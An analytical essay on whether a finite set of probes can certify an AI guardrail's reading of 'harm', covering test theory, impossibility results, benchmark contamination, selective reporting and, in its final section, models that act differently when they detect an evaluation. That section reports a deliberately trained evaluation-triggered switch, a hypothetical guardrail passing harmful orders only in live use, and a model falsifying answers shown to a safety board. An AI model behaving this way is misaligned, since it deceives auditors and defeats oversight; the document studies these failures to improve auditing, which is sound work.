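A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal conditions, called states. Each input makes it produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the problem of testing such machines to Edward Moore, who asked in 1956 how an experimenter could tell whether a black box behaves as designed.

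Take a drug cabinet that stays locked until a nurse scans a badge. The next pull opens it, and then it locks again. The design has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, scan and pull. Starting from a reset each time, the testers run three sequences:

- pull, pull
- scan, scan, pull
- scan, pull, pull

A pull reveals the state because the cabinet should open only when unlocked. The three sequences take the cabinet to each state, apply each input there, and then use one more pull to show which state it has reached. If the cabinet passes and has at most two states, it will respond correctly to every sequence of scans and pulls, however long.

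This recipe is the W-method, which, according to Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vasilevskii and Chow discovered independently. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes it as

$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W,$$

where P is a set of sequences that reach every state of the design, I is the set of inputs, W is a set of sequences that tell the states apart, and k is the number of extra states the real machine might have.

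The limit on states is essential. A faulty cabinet that opens without a badge on the eleventh pull in a row passes all three tests, but it needs ten extra states to count the pulls. Testers who allow for k extra states need 3 × 2ᵏ sequences for this cabinet, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and more than three quadrillion for fifty. With no limit on k, no finite test set is complete because, as Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong on the next one.

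The fault domain is the set of machines that testers are prepared to consider. It usually allows only a small number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse find this surprising for a black box, because one hidden on-off variable can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state lies within k inputs of a state that the testers know how to reach. This allows exponentially many extra states, and they prove that the W-method's tests are still complete. The tests can still miss a fault that lies more than k inputs from those known states. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to other kinds of machine, and its theorem also holds only within a stated fault domain.

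Lee and Yannakakis also assume that the machine doesn't change during the experiment. The hospital can meet this assumption by freezing the model's weights and settings, but a later update would void the result.

### Polynomials of limited degree

Two straight lines that agree at two points are the same line. More generally, if two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 points, they agree everywhere. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with d + 1 zeros, and only the polynomial that is zero everywhere has that many. If the model's estimate of risk is a quadratic function of the dose, its answers at three doses therefore determine its answers at all doses. Without a limit on the degree, somebody could add

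$$c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)(x - x_3)$$

to the correct formula. The addition is zero at the three tested doses and can be as large as you like at the others.

Choosing tests at random can make the comparison possible with even fewer tests. Suppose two different polynomials have degree at most 20, and a tester gives each variable a random whole number from one to a million. The polynomials then agree with a probability of at most 20 in a million, so one test almost always distinguishes them. This works because a polynomial of low degree that is wrong anywhere is wrong almost everywhere. By contrast, a misreading of "harm" can be wrong about patients on thirteen medicines and right about everyone else.

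Polynomials can also describe yes-or-no features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The degree is the largest number of features that the formula multiplies together. If the model's verdict and the intended one both have degree at most 3, auditors need to test only the 1,351 situations with at most three of the twenty features present, because those answers determine the rest. An exception for one exact combination of the twenty features has degree 20, because its formula needs a factor for every feature. Assuming a degree of at most 3 therefore rules out such exceptions.

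Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that a yes-or-no verdict of degree d can depend on at most d × 2ᵈ⁻¹ features. Assuming that the verdict on harm has degree 3 therefore means assuming that at most twelve of the features on the list ever matter.

### Letting one probe stand for its neighbours

If the model's verdict can't change within some small distance of a probe, that probe gives the verdict for every case within that distance. For a single quantity such as the dose, the auditors might divide the range into ten parts and put a probe in each. For two quantities they need 100 probes, and for 20 they need 10²⁰, which would take more than three million years to run at a million probes a second.

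On a continuous scale, the assumption can be true only if the verdict is the same everywhere. Someone could go from a harmless dose to a lethal one in steps too small to change the verdict, so both doses would get the same answer. A more realistic assumption limits how fast the model's estimate of risk changes. Suppose the guardrail blocks at 50%, the estimate at 500 mg is 20%, and the estimate never changes by more than one percentage point per 10 mg. Then the estimate stays below 50% between 200 and 800 mg, and one probe covers that whole interval. A probe covers much less near the blocking point, and one with an estimate of 49% covers only 10 mg on either side.

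### Whether harm has any of these structures

Changing a single word or character in the description of an act can reverse the verdict on whether it is harmful. A surgeon may remove a healthy kidney from a woman who has agreed to donate it to her brother, but the same operation is an assault if she has not agreed. An order for 1.0 mg of a drug becomes a tenfold overdose if the decimal point is left out. Penicillin may be the right treatment for one patient but kill another with the same surname in the next bed.

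The auditors could try to measure distance by meaning instead of wording, so that a situation with consent is far from the same situation without it. To do so, they would need to know which differences matter to harm, which is much of what they wanted the audit to test. They would also have to show that the model's answers don't change abruptly between situations that are close under this measure.

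Changing one thing at a time isn't enough either. *CAGE* (2026), a proposal for certifying the actions of AI agents that use tools, proves that two changes can each pass a separate check but be unsafe together. Suppose a drug is safe up to 100 mg for most patients and up to 90 mg for patients with weak kidneys. The order is for 85 mg, but the figure may be off by 10 mg. An ordinary patient can safely take 95 mg, and a patient with weak kidneys can safely take 85 mg, but 95 mg is too much for a patient with weak kidneys.

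Whether a request is acceptable can change even when its description stays the same. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. Whether helping is still acceptable then depends on a fact that the request may not mention.

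Exceptions are common in the intended meaning too. Cutting someone open is usually a harm, but surgery usually isn't. Surgery without consent is usually a harm, unless the patient is unconscious and will die without it. Even then, it can still be a harm if she refused that operation in writing beforehand. These exceptions have reasons, so they are less arbitrary than a single wrong dose. But an auditor who relies on a family of "reasonable" exceptions has to specify which exceptions it includes.

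A language model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens (word fragments) can receive only finitely many prompts. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, it can in principle be tested exhaustively. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A useful limit on complexity would have to be enormously smaller, and nobody has established one for how a large model understands harm.

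### Building harm from a few principles

People learn to use the word "harm" from a modest number of examples and apply it to new cases with fair agreement. This suggests that the concept has some structure, perhaps a few principles about health, pain, property and consent, rather than being an arbitrary list. If the verdict depended only on the answers to five yes-or-no questions, 32 probes would cover every combination. The idea that harm comes from a few principles is the best reason to hope for a complete audit, and it may well be partly true.

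To rely on it, though, the hospital would need to show that the *model's* reading comes from those five questions. A simple intended meaning doesn't guarantee this. The drug cabinet's design has only two states, but the testers also need a limit on the number of states in the cabinet the factory delivered. The rule for adding whole numbers is also short, but the language models Barman and colleagues tested followed it only up to about the lengths they had seen in training.

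The hospital would also need to show that the model answers each of the five questions correctly. "Did her health get worse?" can be asked about as many situations as "Did she come to harm?", so the auditors would have replaced one unlimited question with five. This could still be progress if some of the new questions are easier. For example, a signed form may settle whether a patient agreed to an operation, although it won't settle whether she understood the form.

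Even simple rules can need very large tests when they are combined. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) considers rules that answer "yes" where k linear inequalities all hold, on a grid with n values of each of d quantities. With at least two quantities and two inequalities, the worst case requires testing every point on the grid. This is because two inequalities can isolate any single point, so the rule "never harmful" is as hard to confirm as it was when one arbitrary exception was allowed. With 100 levels of dose and 100 levels of kidney function, the auditors would need to test all 10,000 combinations.

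Designers could build the guardrail so that it must answer the five questions separately and combine the answers with a fixed table. The table would then be easy to check completely, but the guardrail would miss any harm that the five questions don't cover.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have argued that nobody could ever certify an AI system, even by reading its code. Most of these arguments start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it does.

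*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which for guardrails is as follows. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a guardrail is safe, and that a guardrail that never answers counts as unsafe. Take any program X and build a guardrail that first runs X to the end and then behaves like a guardrail known to be safe. The new guardrail is safe if and only if X finishes. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

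*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every family of concepts, whether some fixed number of examples is enough to teach every concept in it. So no general method can determine whether a complete finite test exists.

#### Hardness and finite observation

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure can meet three conditions at once: it never certifies a misaligned system, it never rejects an aligned one, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

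The first barrier is computational difficulty. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For ordinary networks, the argument instead uses an earlier result that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

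Agarwal's second barrier is closer to the probe audit. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that give the same outputs on that set but differ in how aligned they are. A verifier that has only those outputs must give both systems the same verdict. If one is aligned and the other isn't, the verifier either certifies the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one. The proof is simple because the assumption already includes the claim that many readings fit the same answers. Someone who knows the model belongs to a small enough family can reject that assumption, as with the paracetamol cut-off.

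In Agarwal's own example, each system also has a cut-off. It lies between 0 and 1, and the system counts as aligned if its cut-off is at most 0.05. Systems with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except between those values, so probes elsewhere can't tell them apart. Agarwal proves that n probes always leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and that a cautious verifier will reject some aligned systems if the limit falls in the middle of that gap. But this proof sets the limit after the verifier has chosen the probes. A verifier who already knows that the limit is 0.05 can probe at 0.05, and the answer correctly sorts every system except one whose cut-off is exactly 0.05.

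The paper also reports an experiment with a tiny network that has two inputs and 32 internal units. Agarwal used a fast method of bounding the network's output to check whether the output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The paper presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but the confirmation is weak because a network this small divides the square into at most 529 pieces, with a linear output on each, so a computer could find the exact minimum almost at once. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false in part of the square.

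#### Systems that change

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but nobody can search it completely. The stronger results are that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite hardware configurations, and none can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. A hospital can partly avoid the second problem by freezing its guardrail and auditing each new version before use.

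Another theorem in the paper is that, for any schedule of finite tests, some sequence of systems passes every test and misbehaves at every stage. The proof constructs systems that behave well on the scheduled inputs and badly on all others. This construction requires the schedule to be known in advance. If the auditors freeze the model and then draw probes at random from real cases, such a system will fail almost immediately. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about perfect guarantees, because random sampling only bounds the error rate.

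### Why one model may still be verifiable

These theorems show that no single method works for every system, but they don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. A guardrail that blocks every action is easy to verify because its code shows that it never approves a harmful order. No algorithm can check every possible operating-system kernel, but engineers have proved that a small one, seL4, meets its specification. They managed this by designing the kernel with the proof in mind.

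Hardness results also leave open that a given network is easy to verify, because NP-completeness is about the hardest cases and the network may be far from the hardest. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) overlooks this when it presents five lines of proof and calls each one sufficient to show that alignment is impossible. The barriers it describes are still worst-case even if, as it claims, they remain when a small error is allowed. Großmann, who also thinks that alignment is not solvable in general, is more careful and says that such results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita likewise calls it an empirical question whether a particular deployed system ever fails in the way the theorems allow.

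However, if the hospital's supplier claims that 400 probes settle how the model reads "harm", it has to say which family of readings the model's reading belongs to and why. A critic can reject the claim without finding an actual exception in the network if the supplier has given no reason to exclude one, because the conclusion then doesn't follow from the test results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) defends a similar standard for safety claims in general. It treats them as conjectures that must survive severe tests and must rule out failures instead of summarising successes.

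Reasons of this kind can be partial. For instance, LawZero's semantic anchoring argument makes isolated exceptions like quarm unlikely, but it doesn't list the remaining readings or limit their complexity. Even if it did, we could trust a complete test only as much as we trust the argument.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend supplying the structure from the start. They agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that designers can assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes each fixed system decidable but gives no guarantee about what the system may later become. This objection is weak for a component that the hospital never lets modify itself.

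Nobody has a set of proven operations for building the concept of harm. But the hospital could use simpler programs for some of the guardrail's jobs. A small program could compare each order with a table of maximum doses and known allergies, and engineers could verify it completely against that table. The agent's orders would then have to pass both the program and the guardrail. Catching a dose above the listed maximum would no longer depend on a neural network's concept of harm, although judging a decision to send a patient home early still would.

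## Models fitted to the probes

If a guardrail gets 1,000 random probes right, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 0.3%. That calculation assumes that nobody used those probes to train, adjust or choose the model. But the training data may include the probes or close variants of them, or the developers may try many models and keep one that passes, or adjust a single model until it passes. An error-free run can then be very weak evidence of a low error rate, even if the auditors drew the probes at random and marked the answers correctly.

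A model can become fitted to the probes without anyone cheating and without the model recognising an audit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes a model that overfits the regularities of a test from one that uses signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different contexts, though the two look the same during the audit.

### Probes in the training data

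Developers train language models on much of the public web, so a published probe can easily end up in the training data along with its answer. A model that has memorised the answer about the overdose and the deleted incident report will pass that probe but may still read "harm" as recorded harm everywhere else.

Keeping the probes secret prevents this, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes four other ways information about the answers can reach a model. The auditors may write a secret probe from a published case report that was in the training data. The training data may cover later events that reveal how a case turned out. The probe may be new but follow a familiar pattern. And a model with access to files or the web may find the answer during the test.

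In one of the better tests for judged harm, auditors show the model old charts of patients who seemed fine while taking a drug but whose kidneys failed two years later. If the training data include news reports about the drug, the model can pass by remembering them. A pass would then be no evidence of how the model will judge a drug whose damage nobody has discovered yet.

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents about AI evaluations, and the coders found none that addressed all five routes. They often disagreed about whether a category applied, so the list is more useful as a reminder than as a measurement tool.

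Familiar patterns seem to be very common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also tried filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data, and the best single filter caught only 6.5% of these duplicates.

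They then measured the effect on a reasoning test called MuSR. They split its questions in half, wrote 500 variants of the questions in one half, and put these into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the variants. The gains mostly did not carry over to a related test, although this is weak evidence for Olmo 3, which scored near chance on that test. An auditor who publishes 200 probes and keeps 200 of the same kind secret may therefore get less protection than she expects.

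However, leaked questions don't guarantee a high score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on data that included three full copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after a similar amount of clean training and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples. In *Gaperon* (2025), developers deliberately contaminated a French-English model and had to make test data 16% of the training mix to match Qwen-2-7B, an Alibaba model of similar size.

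Whether contamination matters also depends on what the hospital wants to conclude. Suppose it draws its probes at random from the cases the guardrail will handle, and neither the probes nor their answers have leaked. The rule of three then holds even for a model that only recognises familiar patterns, because the same patterns will come up in use. Such a model is more likely to fail on a kind of case that neither the training data nor the audit included.

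### Keeping the candidate that passes

Developers rarely have just one model to choose from. They save versions during training and vary the settings, and for a guardrail they can also vary the instructions and the wording of H. Suppose the hospital wants an error rate of at most 0.3%, and its supplier has 1,000 candidates that each misjudge 0.5% of cases. The chance that a given candidate gets 1,000 random probes right is

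$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.0067,$$

so on average six or seven of the 1,000 will pass, although none of them is good enough. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 99.9%. The supplier can then show the hospital a perfect result that is perfectly genuine.

The hospital can correct for this if it knows how many candidates there were. A candidate with an error rate above p passes n probes with a probability of at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. The chance that any of m such candidates passes is at most m times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of being misled, gives

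$$m\,e^{-pn} = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{n}.$$

With one candidate and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three again.

| Candidates tried | 95% bound after 1,000 clean probes | Clean probes needed for a bound of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.53% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 3,300 |
| 1 million | 1.68% | 5,600 |

The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a supplier loses little by reporting the true number. It remains valid if the candidates make similar mistakes, although it is then stricter than necessary. If all 1,000 candidates misjudged the same cases, they would pass or fail together, and the chance of any passing would be 0.67%, the same as for a single candidate.

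Selection can also help. If ten of the 1,000 candidates were perfect, a candidate picked at random from those that passed the audit would have about a 60% chance of being perfect, compared with 1% before the audit.

Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

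LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so their difference is noise. That is true, but a company that keeps the higher score benefits from the noise. LMArena's stronger objection is to the estimated size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that trying 20 versions adds about 50 points, but LMArena argues that such results depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

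### Adjusting the model until it passes

When a supplier chooses from a fixed list of candidate models, the probes affect only which one it keeps. If developers see the results and change the model, the probes also affect the next candidate.

The damage depends on how much the developers learn from each attempt. If they hear only "failed" after each unsuccessful attempt and stop at the first pass, every new candidate follows the same message, so they could have listed all the candidates in advance. The correction for m candidates therefore still works, and ten attempts on 1,000 probes give a bound of 0.53%.

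Suppose each report also includes the first probe on the list that the model got wrong. Each report then has 1,000 possible values, so ten reports can lead to 1,000¹⁰ different models. Substituting that number for m in the formula raises the bound to 7.2%.

This is a worst case, and developers who use the reports to correct a real misunderstanding may do much better. But they can easily raise the score without correcting it. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of cases and fails 50 of the 1,000 probes. The developers then train it on those 50 until it gets them right. If it learns only those 50 answers, it will get a perfect score on the probes and still misjudge about 5% of new cases.

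In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how a held-out set can overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out records, because they had also used those records to choose the attributes.

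Their remedy is called the reusable holdout. In the hospital's case, the developers would get a set of practice probes with answers, and the auditors would keep a second, secret set from the same source. When the developers submit a model, a program compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the practice score, which the developers already know. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the score on the secret set with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

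With random labels, this method gave estimates that were off by up to four percentage points. That is much better than 63%, but too imprecise for a hospital that wants an error rate below 0.3%. The formal guarantee requires about 1.7 billion secret probes, by the formula in the proof, to answer 1,000 queries to within one percentage point with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Looser settings worked in their experiment with only 10,000 held-out records, though without the guarantee.

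A larger sample is hard to avoid when questions depend on earlier answers. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), efficient methods for answering arbitrary questions chosen this way need a sample that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. If the questions are fixed in advance, the sample has to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

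Reusing test questions often does less harm in practice than it could in the worst case. When researchers built a new version of a heavily used image-recognition test, the models that did better on the old version also did better on the new one.

### Harm classifiers on new prompts

Some existing guardrails do much worse on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table gives the accuracy of five.

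| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

These figures exaggerate the drop for some models. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will score worse on the new set even if it detects harm equally well. Young's totals imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear drop. Qwen3Guard-8B, however, caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

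Young acknowledges that contamination is only one possible explanation. The public prompts tend to be openly harmful requests, while the new ones are disguised by a plausible professional setting. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A guardrail with no other information about this person could reasonably let the question through, so part of the drop may come from a debatable answer key.

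Other results are even harder to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small classifier, got a perfect F1 score (which combines missed harms and false alarms) on a test that overlapped with public data, but zero on 200 unseen prompts. It may have failed because it was built to detect instructions smuggled into a prompt, while many of the 200 prompts simply ask for something harmful. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), the games company Roblox reports that guardrails with competitive scores on public benchmarks did badly on its own new test, some with F1 scores below 30%. That test follows a detailed set of harm categories, which may differ from the definitions these guardrails had learned.

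General-purpose models may depend less on familiar prompts. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking such a model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised guardrails. The newest models may do better still, but the hospital would have to check this on its own cases.

### What secret and fresh probes restore

The hospital can undo the effect of selection with fairly little work by drawing new probes after the supplier has frozen the model. Suppose seven of the 1,000 candidates passed the original audit. If the auditors test these seven on 1,000 new probes, each again has a 0.67% chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes is below 5%. If the supplier submits only one frozen model for the new audit, the ordinary bound of 0.3% applies, however many candidates it tried before. At two minutes per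 answer, a clinician can write the new answer key in about 33 hours.

Chatbot Arena now does something similar. Under a September 2025 policy, if LMArena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Fresh probes lose much of their value if the supplier can keep trying. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of passing each audit has a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen. The hospital should therefore count every attempt and use the total as m. Training the model on the probes it failed after each round is not guaranteed to improve it. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds of fitting a model and collecting new examples to challenge it.

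Auditors can reuse secret probes, but each use risks exposing them. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can record every probe the auditors send. Singh and colleagues note that companies that connect their own models to Chatbot Arena receive every prompt sent to those models. The hospital could avoid this by running the guardrail on its own machines.

Cases that happen after training ends give stronger protection, because neither the reports about them nor their outcomes can be in the training data. But these cases can still follow old patterns, and they leave out slow harms, because nobody can yet say which of last month's patients will have kidney failure in two years.

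Independent auditors can keep the probes secret, count the attempts and publish the failures, which a supplier has reasons not to do, though the statistics are the same whoever runs the test. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove this conflict of interest, and recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. This works less well if the supplier can choose its auditor, because the supplier may go to several and report only the one that passed its model.

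If the hospital does all of this, it regains a valid bound on the error rate for the mix of cases it sampled. It still doesn't learn how the guardrail treats kinds of situation missing from the sample. For example, if none of last month's patients took more than twelve medicines, a model that reads "harm" as quarm can pass a fresh, secret and independent audit at the first attempt.

### Whether to publish the probes

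Outsiders can't check probes they aren't allowed to see. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so readers have to judge the answer key from a few examples, at least one of which is debatable. If the hospital keeps its probes secret, nobody outside can point out that an answer is wrong or that all the patients are under 60.

As a compromise, auditors can publish the rules for drawing and marking probes in advance, and the probes themselves after the audit, with patients' details removed. Publishing probes drawn at random from ordinary cases does little damage, because auditors can draw new ones from next month's cases. It does more damage when auditors have designed a probe to separate two readings of "harm". There may be only a few good ways to ask about an overdose that nobody recorded, and once they are public, a model can learn to answer all of them correctly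 while still missing unrecorded overdoses in a live activity log.

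## Models that answer differently when they are tested

Suppose the hospital's auditors freeze the guardrail, draw 3,000 probes at random from last month's orders, keep them secret, and find no errors. By the rule of three, the guardrail misjudges at most about 0.1% of such orders. This assumes it would have given the same answers to those orders in live operation. But the probes may have arrived in one batch at night, with codes instead of patients' names and no reply from the pharmacy's computer. If the guardrail's answers depend on any of these signs, the auditors have measured its error rate only on orders that look like a test.

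More probes of the same kind don't help. If signs of a test affect the answers, they are part of the situation, and the audit never includes a live order without them. The earlier correction for a changed mix of cases, 3k/n, therefore doesn't help either. If 1% of the probes happen to look exactly like live orders, only about 30 of the 3,000 are evidence about live orders, and the upper bound on the error rate for those orders is about 10%. A guardrail that misjudges one in twenty of the orders that look live, and none that look like a test, has about a 21% chance of passing the audit.

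### Two models with the same test record

In Santos-Grueiro's terms, an *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure, which determines what an evaluator can observe. An *awareness signal* is anything the model receives that correlates with the regime, such as a date format. The model's answers can depend on this signal even if the model has no concept of a test. An *alignment hypothesis* describes how a model behaves in every possible exchange, whether or not the exchange is part of a test. Two hypotheses are *normatively indistinguishable* if they give the same probability to every result the evaluator could record.

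His theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of exchanges.
2. Models can give different answers depending on the signal.
3. Two hypotheses agree on every exchange in that set and differ on others.

Under these assumptions, no test in the regime can show which of the two hypotheses is true. In the proof, the probability of a whole test record is the product of the probabilities of the model's answers, averaged over the signals the test might give off. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every answer in the record, so they also assign the same probability to the record and to any score an evaluator calculates from it.

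The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, as in Agarwal's argument about systems that give the same outputs on every tested input. That assumption would lead to the same conclusion even if no answer depended on the signal. The signal matters because it makes the usual remedy, random probing, ineffective. If two models differ on 1% of live orders for reasons unrelated to testing, 3,000 random probes will almost certainly reveal the difference. If they differ only when the signs of a test are absent, they can disagree about half of all live orders and still give identical answers to three million probes.

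Santos-Grueiro simulated this with programs that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue railings always marked the danger in the test layouts, but were present only half the time in use. The first program avoided lava everywhere. The second took the safe route when it detected enough railings and a risky shortcut otherwise. In 100,000 test runs each, the first program failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. An auditor who applied the usual statistics to the second program's eight test failures would estimate that it fails at most about 0.014% of the time, but its failure rate in use was over 3,000 times higher.

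He doesn't conclude that a model that passes is probably deceptive, or that testing is useless. He uses information theory to prove that the less the signal reveals about whether the guardrail is being audited, the less its behaviour can differ between audits and live operation. For a simpler version of this bound, suppose someone who saw everything the guardrail receives, and made the best possible use of it, could tell audits from live operation 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The error rate in live operation can then be at most two percentage points higher than in the audit.

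The hospital could try to get near that figure by sending probes through the live system in the usual format, mixed in with real orders. But two points is still 20 times the 0.1% that the clean probes seemed to show. The auditors also can't know how well the best possible guesser would do, only how well their own guessers did.

### A switch built on purpose

To show that real language models can behave like the second program, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to answer any request with the label "refuse" if an opening message announced an evaluation, and with "comply" if the message announced real use. It gave the intended label every time on requests it had not seen before, so it would have looked perfectly cautious to an evaluator who always used the first message.

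He then reworded the opening messages without changing their meaning and ran 2,880 more tests.

| Meaning of the reworded message | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model gave the intended label in only 459 cases, or 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro compares this with the original 100% and takes the 84-point gap as the share of cases in which the model followed a different policy. That overinterprets the gap, because the model gave no label in about four-fifths of the failures. The table supports the simpler conclusion that the switch depended on particular words, because the model behaved almost identically in tests and in use once the wording changed.

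A deliberately built example proves that such a model can exist and that making one takes little data. It can't show how often ordinary training produces one, because the training here rewarded the model for answering differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro also offers the model as evidence that a preference for simple solutions won't prevent this behavior. This is weak evidence, because even the simplest solution that fit the training examples had to include the behavior.

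The theorem applies whether the model depends on the signal because it has overfitted the test (*fragile* dependence) or because it uses the signal to pursue different aims in different settings (*strategic* dependence). For example, a strategic guardrail might judge every order correctly in audits but let one agent's harmful orders through in live use.

The hospital would have to respond differently to a fragile guardrail and a strategic one. Auditors may be able to expose a fragile guardrail just by writing the probes in the format of the live log, and its errors don't consistently favour any outcome. A strategic guardrail makes errors where they serve its aim, and if the auditors remove one sign that it is being tested, its behaviour may come to depend on another.

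### What current models do

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports 2025 results by Needham and colleagues, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where people scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81. These models are now old. A guardrail that reviews an agent's commands would be used on agentic tasks, where tests were easier to recognize than in chats.

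OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this recognition grew during one stage of training its model o3. The stage used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error towards a reward, to make the model more capable, and it included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in capability tests.

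A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model answers a survey privately and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers look too power-seeking. During the same stage of training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also recognise a test but guess wrongly what the testers want.

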